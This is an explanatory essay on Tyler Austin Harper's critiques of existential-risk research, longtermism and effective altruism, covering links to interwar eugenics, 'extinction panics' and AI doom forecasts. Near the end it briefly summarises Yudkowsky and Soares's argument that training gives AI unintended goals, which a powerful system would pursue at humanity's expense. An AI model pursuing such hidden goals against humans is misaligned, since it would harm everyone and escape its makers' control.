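# Tyler Austin Harper on Rationalists, Effective Altruists and Longtermism

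## Who is Tyler Austin Harper, and whom do the essays criticise?

Tyler Austin Harper is a staff writer at *The Atlantic* and a literary scholar who studies the history of Western fears about human extinction. Since 2021 he has published essays on the people who now worry most about humanity's survival: philosophers who study threats to the species, billionaires who fund that research, and AI engineers who fear their own machines. Harper argues that they repeat older patterns of thought, some of them ugly. The rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists have close ties to the people in these essays, but Harper's main essays on extinction name none of these three communities, so identifying whom he is criticising takes some care.

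### Career and writings

Harper earned a doctorate in comparative literature at New York University, then taught literature, film and the history of science at Bates College in Maine as an assistant professor of environmental studies. The author's note to The Atlantic's *There Is Already a Word for the Deep Moral Failures of AI* (2026) gives these details and lists him as a co-host of the podcast *Time to Say Goodbye*. The Bates job came at the very end of 2019, according to *Tyler Austin Harper's Take on Woke Campus Life is Worth a Read* (Sexton, 2026), a blog post about Harper's own account of the college. He began writing for *The Atlantic* in 2023 and later joined its staff, according to Briefly's *The Atlantic Hires Jenna Johnson and Dan Zak as Senior Editors*.

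The essays draw on Harper's research for a book, *The Paranoid Animal: Human Extinction Before the Bomb*, which was under contract with Princeton University Press in 2024. According to a speaker's biography from that year at the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, Harper argues that British writers and scientists changed how they imagined human extinction between 1800 and 1945. Romantic-era authors, influenced by geological theories of sudden catastrophe, treated it as fate. After Darwin, their successors came to see it as a risk that technology might reduce, and Harper sees this second attitude as a forerunner of today's debates about AI, nuclear war and climate change. His training suits him to trace where an idea came from, but gives him no special authority on how dangerous AI is.

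The texts that matter here, in order:

- **September 2021, *Los Angeles Review of Books*.** Harper (2021), in *Elites Against Extinction*, reviews Thomas Moynihan's book *X-Risk* and ties research on human extinction to eugenics, the movement to alter the human population by controlling who has children.
- **November 2022, *The Daily Beast*.** "Elon Musk's Secret Obsession Explains Everything He Does", an opinion piece in The Daily Beast, is about Musk's belief that he is saving the world.
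- **January 2024, *The New York Times*.** Harper (2024), in *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, compares present fears with those of the 1920s and introduces the term "extinction panic" for a short, intense bout of pessimism about humanity's future.
- **Early 2024, Vox.** In an interview with Illing, in *Are we in the middle of an extinction panic?*, Harper explains what specialists mean by existential risk and says that a "science fiction ideology" has hold of Silicon Valley.
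- **June 2025, *The Atlantic*.** The argument of The Atlantic's *What happens when people don't understand how AI works* (2025) is that technology executives mislead the public by describing language models as if they had minds.
- **June 2026, *The Atlantic*.** The essay on "deep moral failures" turns to Christian critics of AI, and to the word "sin", for a defence of human dignity.

The June 2025 essay differs a little from the others because in it Harper complains that people think too highly of AI. He calls language models "impressive probability gadgets" that guess which word is likely to come next. The blogger jsr6720 quotes the line in *AI and the man behind the curtain* and thinks it captures the essential point, but calls it an oversimplification. The line describes fairly well how developers first train these models, but it settles little about what the models can do or whether they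 are dangerous.

### Rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists

The rationalists are the community that formed around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the website LessWrong. Their stated aim is better reasoning, and Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* describes a community that works out how people can make good decisions and come to true beliefs. AI was one of its concerns from the beginning. According to the magazine Arc, Yudkowsky, who had no degree, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 hoping to bring about superhuman machines. But he now holds that nobody knows how to build such a machine without it wiping out humanity, and he wants an indefinite pause in AI research.

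Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Its best-known founders are the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. In 2009 they set up Giving What We Can. Its members have pledged more than $2 billion to charities they judge effective, according to The New York Review of Books. The movement got its name in 2011. Much of its work concerns global health and poverty, subjects on which Ord has advised the World Health Organization and the World Bank.

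Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a central moral concern today. The reasoning owes a good deal to Derek Parfit, whom Ord calls a mentor. Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with a war that kills everyone. He supposed that most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because any future generations would descend from the surviving one per cent. Anyone who accepts this has a strong reason to make preventing extinction one of their highest priorities. According to *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a hostile article in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, Ord and MacAskill introduced the word to describe the view of a prominent subset of effective altruists, many of them at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The philosopher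 Nick Bostrom founded that institute in 2005, three years after coining the term "existential risk".

The groups developed in contact with one another. Crary (2026), in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, notes that Ord was working with Bostrom by 2006, that Yudkowsky used the phrase "effective altruism" in a 2007 post, and that Ord was active on one of Yudkowsky's blogs by 2009. Crary, a critic of the movement, concludes that effective altruism stemmed from discussions about topics connected with advanced AI. The dates show that the founders knew one another's work early, but they are weaker evidence about motive, since someone can read a blog about AI and then start a charity for unrelated reasons. Asher Kessler, writing in the *International Journal of Communication*, instead traces the influence through longtermism, describing it as an ideology that joined Bostrom's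 philosophy to effective altruism and to how Silicon Valley talks about the future.

Although these groups overlap, their members hold different views. Brennan's essay answers Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist who, with the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru, coined the acronym TESCREAL to cover these three groups and four futurist ones. Brennan, who writes as a defender of the communities, grants that the label is useful because it brings out premises that people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. For instance, Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both assume that AI will do much to shape the future and that minds descended from ours can spread across the stars, yet Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop and Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths. Brennan objects that Torres treats shared premises as shared beliefs. Many effective altruists worry about AI but have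 no interest in becoming posthuman, and some people make a career of pandemic prevention while giving a fifth of their salary for malaria nets. Brennan was not writing about Harper, but the same caution applies to extending Harper's points about Bostrom or Musk to people who donate for malaria nets.

### What counts as an existential risk

In 2021, Harper defined existential risks as threats that could bring about extinction or "permanent civilizational collapse". In the Vox interview, he gave the wider definition that specialists use, under which an existential risk could either cause human extinction or prevent the species from achieving its fullest potential.

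Harper uses an example about space. Suppose people live on Earth in peace and comfort for as long as the planet stays habitable, but something prevents them from ever leaving. Nobody dies early, but on the wider definition this can still be an existential catastrophe, because the far larger number of people who might have lived around other stars never will. Harper therefore warns that when somebody in Silicon Valley calls AI an existential risk, they may mean that it could kill everyone or that it could curtail what humanity might become. Harper thinks the second meaning leads to "wacky territory" rather fast.

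The warning about vocabulary is fair, but the space example is the oddest case the definition covers. Brennan illustrates the same half of the definition with a dystopia like the one in Orwell's *1984*, which almost anyone would count as a disaster if it could never end. The loss also has to be permanent, so a century's delay in leaving Earth would not qualify. Whether never leaving would qualify depends on how much of humanity's potential one believes lies in space, which no measurement will settle. Musk clearly believes that much of it lies there. Deccan Herald's *The techno-futuristic philosophy behind Elon Musk's mania* reports that he told the television host Jesse Watters that humans must settle other planets because the expanding sun will one day incinerate Earth, though he added that this is several hundred million years away.

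An eschatology is a doctrine about the end of history or of the world. Religions have them, and secular movements can too. TIME's *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* argues that eschatologies matter because what people believe is coming determines what they feel obliged to do now. Millenarianism is the narrower belief that a total transformation of the world is near, often through catastrophe followed by paradise. A physicist who expects the universe to run down in trillions of years has an eschatology of sorts but is not a millenarian. Harper uses neither word in the essays of 2021, January 2024 and June 2026.

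### The money in 2021, and since

"Billionaires are quietly bankrolling existential risk research," Harper wrote in 2021. According to his essay, Jaan Tallinn, formerly of Skype, had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts, and had given money to the Future of Humanity Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Musk sat on the advisory boards of both institutes Tallinn co-founded and had given millions to each. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker which Harper describes as run by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had pledged more than $15 million to the Future of Humanity Institute. Torres had made a similar point two months earlier in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), writing that Tallinn and Musk had both given large sums to Bostrom's Future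 of Humanity Institute.

How much these grants show is open to dispute. *Remarks about longtermism*, an Effective Altruism Forum post replying to Torres, points out that a gift of $1.5 million is small by Musk's standards and modest by the standards of research funding. That is true, but the same amount can keep a philosophy institute open for years. The grants are good evidence that a few rich men kept a small field going, but they don't show that the donors chose its conclusions, and Harper doesn't say that they did.

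Much of that picture has since changed. Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, and Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Tallinn kept funding work on AI risk, largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, while Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. Critics now focus on a different source of money. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) called the AI developer Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and predicted in September 2026 that its stock-market listing would send billions of dollars to the movement. The listing took place on November 19, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026). It made shareholders rich on paper, but the donations are still only a forecast by a determined opponent of the movement.

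### Which essay names which group

The 2021 essay is about what Harper calls the "x-risk" crowd. He names Bostrom, Moynihan, the astronomer Martin Rees and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, and then the funders. He also mentions Jeff Bezos and Richard Branson for their private space launches. The essay never uses the words "effective altruism" or "longtermism", and it uses "rationalism" only once, for the philosophy of the Enlightenment. Harper had once shared a panel with Moynihan and found him thoughtful and modest. Torres had written that Bostrom's philosophy held all the ingredients of a genocidal catastrophe, and Harper found that article "rather hyperbolic". Torres now calls effective altruism "a dangerous cult", but that phrase should not be attributed to Harper.

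Harper's January 2024 *New York Times* essay discusses a different set of people, including "Silicon Valley doomers", Musk, and Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google to warn about the technology. His wider target is "politicians, executives and technologists", along with climate pessimists on the left and survivalists on the right. The three communities are again absent. Harper sides with them in one respect, asking governments to take AI and other existential risks seriously and to fund work on them.

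Harper criticises the AI industry in both *Atlantic* essays. In the 2025 essay, he discusses statements by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In the June 2026 essay, he accuses many of Silicon Valley's leaders of trying to create a "successor species", digital minds that would take over from humans as the next stage of evolution. He also complains there about journalists, academics and activists who discuss AI "in utilitarian terms", writing about its energy use, its biased algorithms and its effect on jobs. He is not referring to effective altruists, although effective altruism owes much to utilitarian philosophy.

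Harper has written very little about effective altruism as a charitable movement. In the essays of 2021, January 2024 and June 2026, he does not discuss Giving What We Can, malaria nets, or the practice of comparing charities by how much good each dollar does. He comes closest when he cites Open Philanthropy's pledge to Bostrom's institute as an example of rich people paying for research on extinction. The essays contain no argument against giving a tenth of one's income to global health.

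## How does Harper connect existential-risk thinking to eugenics?

In *X-Risk*, a history of ideas about extinction, Moynihan treats the discovery that humanity could die out as a triumph of Enlightenment reason. Harper, who reviewed the book in 2021, replies that extinction was also "a hobbyhorse of the eugenics movement" and that Moynihan kept this out of the book. He calls Moynihan the informal in-house historian of Bostrom's Oxford institute.

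### From Darwin to Julian Huxley

Harper begins with Darwin, writing that before *On the Origin of Species* (1859), people imagined extinction as the result of sudden upheavals that nobody could control. Darwin presented it as an ordinary process, in which small changes added up over very long periods. Because this danger was slow, people could foresee it and plan against it. Many of Darwin's readers accepted that humans could go extinct like any other animal, but they still thought humans were special because no other animal could worry about its evolutionary future or try to secure it.

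Harper dates the eugenics movement from *Inquiries into Human Faculty and Its Development* (1883), by Darwin's cousin Francis Galton. He says economic anxiety and racial nativism dominated the movement in the United States, while British eugenicists had grander ambitions. The physician Caleb Saleeby declared in 1909 that "eugenics is going to save the world." Harper thinks that after the First World War this conviction became the belief that humanity has a unique moral duty to survive "whatever the cost", and that this belief still influences research on existential risk.

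Most of his evidence comes from the 1920s and 1930s:

- 1923: The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, in *Daedalus*, imagined "ectogenesis", the growing of embryos outside the womb. It saves a civilisation that would otherwise have collapsed because its "less desirable members" had too many children.
- 1924: The Oxford philosopher F. C. S. Schiller warned in *Tantalus* that humanity's future "has always been precarious". He hoped eugenics would make it safer.
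- 1926: Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern evolutionary theory, argued that guided evolution might protect civilisations from decay. In the same year the philosopher Anthony Ludovici proposed "controlled and legalized infanticide" as a replacement for birth control.
- 1928: The doctor Charles Bond, giving the Galton Lecture, compared poor people whom he considered biologically feeble to "parasitic cancer cells". More births among the elite, he said, might decide "race survival".
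- 1934: The biologist Julian Huxley wrote that man could become "the conscious trustee of Evolution".
- 1936: Huxley, in his own Galton Lecture, warned that "Humanity will gradually destroy itself". Harper takes this as a prediction of what would happen without eugenics.

Haldane's book is harder to interpret than Harper's quotation suggests. Haldane (1923), in *Daedalus, or, Science and the Future*, put the history of ectogenesis into an imaginary essay by "a rather stupid undergraduate" 150 years in the future. In his own voice he made fun of the "eugenic official", a mixture of "the policeman, the priest and the procurer". But he added that the eugenicist's goals would probably be reached very differently, so he was mocking the method more than the aim. A contemporary review, World Socialist Movement's *What is the Future of Civilisation?*, attributes the worry about fertility to Haldane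 himself and notes that Schiller spent about nine pages on the same fear. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of debates about the new biology, counts both Haldane and Julian Huxley among the "prominent proponents of eugenics".

Julian Huxley (1936) also took a mixed position in *Eugenics and Society*, a lecture he gave to the Eugenics Society on February 17, 1936. He rejected Nazi race theory but still sorted people into superior and inferior stocks. He dismissed Nordic supremacy as "a myth like any other myth", which supports Harper's remark that Huxley opposed racial eugenics. By the end of the lecture he was calling for "faster reproduction of superior stocks", though he thought this impossible without changing the social system, and he urged eugenicists to treat social reform as an ally. He predicted that many people would defend Germany's new eugenic measures, but objected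 that a course ending in overpopulation and war would be "essentially dysgenic", meaning that it would lower the hereditary quality of the population.

Several of the men on Harper's list feared the decline of civilisation but said little about human extinction, which is a weakness in the list. They still fit the definition he used in 2021, which included permanent collapse. But they saw the danger in other people having children, which is a very different threat from an engineered virus or a hostile machine.

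### The missing word in Moynihan's book

Harper complains that the word "eugenics" "does not appear once in 424 pages" of Moynihan's book (the heading of his review lists 272 pages). He calls the omission "obviously intentional" and accuses Moynihan of using euphemisms. Moynihan describes Haldane's eugenics, for example, as the "daring task of redirecting our own evolution", and suggests that ectogenesis anticipated the radical feminism of Shulamith Firestone without mentioning that Haldane saw it as a tool for selective breeding. Near the end of the book, Moynihan writes that the way to "maturity over extinction" is "the path of bioenhancement". Harper reads this as a wish to rehabilitate eugenics.

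Anyone with a searchable copy can check for the word, but the motive is harder to establish. Moynihan seems not to have answered Harper in print. "Bioenhancement" could mean a treatment an adult chooses or a programme for selecting embryos, and Harper doesn't show which Moynihan wants.

Still, the omission is hard to defend by Moynihan's own standards. According to CSER's *Thomas Moynihan*, a profile from the Cambridge centre that Tallinn co-founded, he thinks it vital to remember how much worldviews change, because this helps people see what they may be missing now. A history written for that purpose would seem to need to include a group of eminent scientists who felt sure they knew how to save humanity, and whose programme ended in disgrace.

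Moynihan (2020) makes a good case in *Existential risk and human extinction* that existential-risk thinking is older than eugenics. He traces it to three Enlightenment developments. Geology revealed Earth's catastrophic past, demography made it possible to think of humanity as one vulnerable species, and the mathematics of probability gave people a way to assess distant dangers. All three began well before Galton. Eugenics is therefore one ancestor among several, and Harper himself calls his account a "partial history".

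Harper also concedes that existential-risk researchers aren't villains. He calls their aims of preventing extinction and leaving a livable world "laudable", and he thinks Torres's charge of genocidal potential goes too far. He grants that many early eugenicists had noble aims too. Haldane was a committed anti-imperialist who died an Indian citizen, and many eugenicists saw their work as part of the struggle against capitalist inequality. This last concession supports Harper's argument, because it means that good intentions don't protect against the mistake he is describing.

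### The stronger claim of Gebru and Torres

Gebru and Torres go further than Harper, arguing that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, a system at least as capable as people across most tasks, descends from eugenics. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's research institute, the values behind much of that pursuit are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition", and racism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread among the people involved. In Truthdig's public discussion *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru said she had been surprised to find "a direct link to eugenics".

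Torres explained the link there by describing two waves of eugenics. Eugenicists in the first wave tried to change who had children, so that certain traits would become more common over many generations. Those in the second, which began with the genetic engineering of the 1970s, aimed to alter people directly. Transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves radically, came out of the first wave, when some eugenicists asked why they should stop at perfecting humans if they could create something superior. Their successors later adopted the methods of the second wave, and Torres thinks longtermism absorbed the resulting vision of the future.

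Harper shows a resemblance between existential-risk researchers and the eugenicists, but he doesn't trace how ideas passed from one group to the other. He says that the interwar belief in humanity's unique duty to survive still influences research on existential risk. He also says that both groups see Darwinian biology as a turning point, though nearly every biologist would agree with that. His history stops with Julian Huxley just after the Second World War and resumes with Bostrom in 1999. Huxley does connect the two periods, since he popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, but Harper's essay doesn't include this link.

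Torres also finds a closer textual parallel between existential-risk thinking and eugenics than any in Harper's essay. In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, which calls longtermism "eugenics on steroids", Torres points out that Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks included "dysgenic pressures". Bostrom meant the possibility that less intellectually talented people would outbreed the more talented, a worry very close to Haldane's and Schiller's. But he added in the same paper that IQ scores had been rising and that evolution was too slow for the effect to matter before other developments overtook it. Torres also discusses a racist email that Bostrom wrote as a graduate student in 1996, and finds his later apology evasive. However, Torres also quotes a transhumanist statement, written mostly by Bostrom, that condemns the coercion of the old eugenics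 programmes and rejects their "racialist and classist assumptions".

Whether transhumanism is a kind of eugenics depends partly on the definition. Taking a drug to improve one's memory is not eugenics if the term means controlling who has children, but it could be if the term covers any attempt to improve the human stock, as could much of medicine. Torres takes a middle position, calling transhumanism "liberal eugenics" and arguing that it would restrict freedom in practice even if nobody intended it to.

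Brennan's reply to Torres in the magazine *Asterisk* concentrates on conduct and says little about ancestry. Brennan argues that Torres has not shown that the people under this label do anything extreme. They raise money, advise governments and try to persuade influential people, as all social movements do. Some longtermist philosophers debate whether a tiny reduction in extinction risk could justify killing people, but they generally treat that conclusion as a paradox to escape. Brennan also thinks concern for people who don't yet exist is ordinary, since anyone who accepts higher petrol prices to limit climate change in the next century shares it.

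This is a good answer to predictions of atrocity, but a weaker one to the claim that the old attitudes survive, because people can hold such attitudes without doing anything extreme. As for Brennan's complaint that Torres lumps too many people together, Globaia stresses in its notes on the Gebru and Torres paper that the paper's claim is about the ideologies behind the race for general intelligence, and that not everyone connected with them holds every view.

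### Does an idea's origin count against it?

Rejecting a claim because of its origin is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Genetics is a good example. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) describes how genetics and eugenics "co-evolved" in the early twentieth century and stayed connected through the 1940s and beyond, although some geneticists openly opposed the movement. Fisher and Haldane, who are both on Harper's list, did much to build modern genetics. This history is no reason to doubt that genes exist. Likewise, Bond's opinion of the poor has no bearing on whether an engineered virus could kill everyone.

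An idea's ancestry matters more when the idea rests on a value judgement that people may have inherited without examining. The eugenicists thought they knew which humans were desirable. Researchers who use the wider definition of existential risk, which includes the loss of humanity's potential, need some view of what that potential is. In Current Affairs, Torres says that for longtermists it involves replacing humanity with a superior "posthuman" species, colonising the universe and creating vast numbers of people in computer simulations. Torres is a critic, but Moynihan does write that maturity may mean leaving "our evolutionary past behind". Harper's history gives readers a reason to ask who chose these goals and whether other people would choose them too, but much less reason to doubt someone who only wants to prevent human extinction.

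This problem remains even without coercion. In *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck*, a dialogue on the rationalist blog Astral Codex Ten, one character argues that forced sterilisation and gas chambers were evil but that eugenics need not involve them. The character suggests paying the most talented people to have lots of children. That scheme is voluntary, but someone still has to decide who counts as talented.

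Harper ends with a story about overconfidence. Soon after the bombing of Hiroshima, Julian Huxley addressed about 18,000 people at a "crisis meeting" on nuclear weapons in Madison Square Garden. He suggested dropping a few hundred atomic bombs on the polar regions to melt the ice and give the world a warmer, more pleasant climate. The nuclear danger was real, but his remedy would have been catastrophic.

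Effective altruists debated Harper's essay soon after it appeared. One longtermist conceded that efforts to prevent extinction indisputably have racist and eugenic precedents, and that people should worry when a largely white, Western and male group plans the future for everyone. But the same writer called it absurd to equate transhumanism with eugenics, and said longtermists already knew about this history and took its dangers seriously. Moynihan's book counts against that last claim if a history of the subject by a sympathetic insider never used the word "eugenics".

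Another participant objected that extinction would kill people of every race, so preventing it could hardly be racist. Someone answered with a hypothetical in which a few rich people, nearly all of them white, survive in bunkers, so humanity is saved but most of the world gains nothing. When asked for a harm that had already happened, the first writer pointed to effective altruists who had moved their money and work from global poverty to the far future. The objector replied that this is a net harm only if one leaves out people not yet born.

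They disagreed most sharply over who should decide. The first writer thought a small minority should be very wary of acting alone on values that most people reject. The objector replied that most people in 1500 would have accepted slavery, and asked whether that would have been a reason to stop campaigning against it.

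## Why does Harper call fear of AI an extinction panic, and does the history show that the fear is mistaken?

Harper argues that fear of the end of the world never goes away, but rises and falls. Rapid changes in science, technology or geopolitics set off an extinction panic, which fades once people get used to the changes. In his January 2024 essay for *The New York Times*, he places the 2020s in the middle of one. Fear of AI is part of it, alongside fears about the climate, new pandemics, a third world war and falling birth rates. His example from the AI industry is the "near coup" at OpenAI in late 2023, when the board briefly removed Altman. Harper attributes it at least partly to a dispute over whether AI could soon threaten humanity with extinction.

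To Harper, fear becomes an extinction panic when people are convinced that humanity is "flawed and beyond redemption" and will destroy itself. He describes a student at a dinner who took planetary collapse for granted and only wanted to know whether to buy guns. But he doesn't present the history as proof that AI is safe. He writes that the echo of the 1920s "doesn't mean that today's fears have no basis", and that the history should help people tell old alarmism from real dangers.

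Still, Harper takes comfort from the history. He writes that people have always foretold doom and "we don't appear to be very good at it," as nearly every generation has thought it would be the last and the species is still here.

### The prophets of the 1920s

Harper mainly compares the fear of AI with fears in the decade after the First World War, when eugenicists were also worrying about the decay of civilisation. Winston Churchill (1924) argued in *Shall we all commit suicide?*, a magazine essay published that September, that humanity now had the tools to exterminate itself. He wondered whether a bomb the size of an orange might one day destroy a whole block of buildings, and speculated about pilotless aircraft and biological weapons. The novelist H. G. Wells, a socialist, expected a "scientific war" that would lead to extinction or to a degradation beyond anyone's understanding. Haldane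 wrote that if people could use the forces inside the atom, only divine intervention would save them from annihilation.

Others feared machines. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) ends with artificial workers wiping out humanity. In 1921 the detective-story writer R. Austin Freeman published a treatise warning that dependence on technology was degrading the species and might destroy it. Harper also describes Makoto Nishimura, a Japanese biology professor. When *R.U.R.* opened in Tokyo in 1923, Nishimura found its ending so convincing that he set out to build benevolent robots as protection against dangerous ones.

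These people forecast weapons better than Harper's remark about doom-telling suggests. Harper himself calls the predictions uncanny, but he leaves out what Haldane wrote next. After the sentence about annihilation in *Callinicus*, Haldane (1925) reassured readers that the day was very remote. Physicists could only bombard atoms with particles, of which perhaps one in a million hit, and he compared this to firing keys at a safe door from a machine-gun a mile away. He expected the problem to remain unsolved when one of his successors was lecturing to holidaymakers on the moon. The United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945, twenty years later and before anyone had reached the moon. One of the best scientists of the period had described the danger correctly, and his only mistake was telling people not to worry about it yet.

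Churchill did better a few years later in "Fifty Years Hence", an essay in *Thoughts and Adventures* (online edition, Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2023). He wrote that scientists had no doubt nuclear energy existed and lacked only "the match to set the bonfire alight". He also mentioned Čapek's play and thought beings like its robots might be possible within fifty years, though he expected people to grow them under glass. That forecast was wrong. The fears of the 1920s about weapons therefore proved much more accurate than the fears about robots.

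### Is it a panic of the elite?

Harper suggests that extinction panics are a kind of elite panic, in which powerful people create and spread fear because they are anxious about keeping their privileges as society changes. A century ago, these people were eugenicists, right-leaning politicians such as Churchill, and socialist scientists such as Haldane. Today they are politicians, executives and technologists.

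Churchill fits this description fairly well. In the essay that Distributed Proofreaders Canada reproduces, he dismissed democracy as unfit to guide progress and doubted that voters could choose the right course amid such enormous changes. Modern AI also offers some support, since Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

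But the public is, if anything, more worried than the elite. In 2025 Harper cited a Pew survey in which 56 per cent of AI experts thought AI would make the United States better, compared with 17 per cent of American adults, in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *'AI Is Not Intelligent'*. He welcomed the public's suspicion as "something to build on". Conti (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*, describes Americans' attitudes in more recent polls as ranging mostly from ambivalence to horror. People can dislike AI without expecting extinction, so these surveys don't refute Harper, but they make it harder to argue that alarm about AI is limited to the powerful. It is also hard to explain Hinton's departure from Google as an attempt to protect his privileges.

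Public discussion of extinction has also followed the wave Harper describes. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Then, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, people started using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties and stopped talking about the end of the world. But AI became more capable during those same years, and people can get used to a danger that hasn't shrunk.

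### How much does survival prove?

Harper gives no probabilities, so the figures here are invented purely for illustration. Suppose someone is undecided between two views of the modern world. On the first, the risk of extinction is 1 per cent per century, and on the second it is 20 per cent. This person gives the two views even odds. A century passes and humanity survives. Survival had a 99 per cent chance on the first view and an 80 per cent chance on the second, so by Bayes's rule the probability of the dangerous view is now:

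0.80 / (0.80 + 0.99) ≈ 45 per cent

It was 50 per cent before, so a hundred years of survival has hardly changed it, because survival was the likely outcome on both views. Ten such centuries would bring the figure down to about 11 per cent, which would be reassuring. But nobody had nuclear weapons before 1945, and nobody has yet lived with machines smarter than people, so the earlier centuries are weak evidence about either.

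One can also count panics instead of centuries. Harper names four before the present one: the alarm that new geology and palaeontology caused in early-nineteenth-century England, the 1920s, the nuclear scares of the Cold War, and the fears of famine and overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event from a short record by adding one to the number of times it has happened and dividing by the number of trials plus two. Extinction has happened in none of the four panics, so the rule gives (0 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about a 17 per cent chance of extinction in the next one.

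The 17 per cent shows how little four cases can rule out, but it isn't a forecast. The rule starts from complete ignorance (with no trials it gives 50 per cent) and treats every panic as the same sort of event. Harper doesn't think they were the same, since he blames some on faulty or misread science and says the nuclear ones had a real basis. Someone who counted forty generations of failed prophecy would get about 2 per cent, although most of those generations had no means of destroying the species.

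The record is also biased, because nobody would be left to write the history of an extinction panic that proved entirely right. Historians will therefore always find that every such panic so far was a false alarm, whether the risk was tiny or large. Smaller catastrophes would leave survivors to record them, so the fact that no war since 1945 has killed half of humanity is some evidence that the world is less fragile than the pessimists feared. It may also be evidence that their warnings worked, since it is hard to tell afterwards whether a danger was prevented or never existed.

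### Does the charge of fatalism fit?

Harper objects to panic on practical grounds, because it can bring about what it predicts. People who believe that self-destruction is part of human nature may see no reason to work for survival, and if they stop, they are more likely to perish. He lists three such convictions: that people are too selfish to stop climate change, too violent to avoid war with China, and too greedy to develop AI slowly and safely. In a New York Times newsletter introducing the essay, he added that stubborn optimism can also be self-fulfilling.

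This is a reasonable warning about despair, but several of the people he discusses had not despaired. He reads Churchill's 1924 essay as holding out little hope, but Churchill ended it by stressing the importance of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations. The historian Freeman (2010), in *Churchill Asks the Perennial Question*, describes it as the first of a series of articles supporting the League. League officials evidently thought the essay would make people act, because they reprinted it as a pamphlet in the United States and distributed more than 250,000 copies in two weeks. Haldane expected more wars, but he thought people could prevent war by studying its causes scientifically, as they had done with most epidemics.

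Longtermists are an even poorer fit. They want to spend money and careers on preventing extinction, which makes sense only if the risk is large enough to matter and people can reduce it.

The hardest case is Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Nate Soares, a fellow AI researcher. According to Konstantinou's *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom at 99.5 per cent and Soares above 95 per cent. Yudkowsky once advised young podcast listeners not to expect a long life. That sounds like fatalism, and a listener who believed it might well give up.

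But Yudkowsky and Soares are predicting what will happen if somebody builds superhuman AI, and they think governments can stop that from happening. Soares compares the situation to being in a car that is heading for a cliff and needs to stop. Their pessimism is also based on how AI is trained, rather than on the human viciousness Harper describes. They think training gives an AI goals that its makers did not intend, however virtuous those makers are, and that a sufficiently powerful system would pursue those goals at humanity's expense. Konstantinou doubts this argument, objecting that wanting to cross the street doesn't give anyone a reason to conquer the city, but his objection is about how AI would behave.

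The belief that people are too greedy to slow down may be more harmful inside the companies, because an executive who is sure that rivals will never stop has an excuse for not stopping either.

Harper's proposals are closer to the doomers' programme than his tone suggests. He thinks society has got into the habit of leaving AI, space and clean energy to private businesses and billionaires, and he wants government programmes and international cooperation instead. In a January essay published by Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a writer who fears extinction also thinks that survival, if it is possible, probably depends on international cooperation to restrict AI until researchers know how to align it.

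Yudkowsky and Soares go much further. They want a worldwide ban on frontier AI research, which states would enforce by destroying rogue data centres if necessary, even at the risk of nuclear war. Harper proposes no ban. He expects humanity to continue a "tightrope walk" between technological progress and self-annihilation, and he doesn't explain what his government programmes would do about a dangerous model. The ban is more specific, but it could be hard to enforce. Konstantinou points out that AI keeps needing less computing power for the same work, and that a human brain runs on about 20 watts. If a dangerous system could eventually run on a small machine, inspecting large data centres wouldn't be enough, and enforcement might require surveillance of everybody.

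Harper's example of successful action is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. He notes that armies did not use chemical weapons on European battlefields in the Second World War. But the protocol did not stop Italy from using mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s. Haldane, one of the prophets Harper discusses, was calmer about gas than the ban's supporters and opposed the ban. In *Callinicus* he defended chemical warfare, arguing that gas was more humane than shells and that mustard gas had killed fewer than 4,000 of its 150,000 British casualties.

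### Earlier AI hype and the machines of 2026

Harper's second reason for calm is that enthusiasm about AI has collapsed before. He writes that machines did not replace human life and labour as some people in the 1920s predicted, nor did they in the 1960s or the 1980s, "two other flash-in-the-pan periods of A.I. hype". Enthusiasm faded each time because the machines could not do what their promoters had promised. Whether today's enthusiasm will fade in the same way depends on what the machines can do now.

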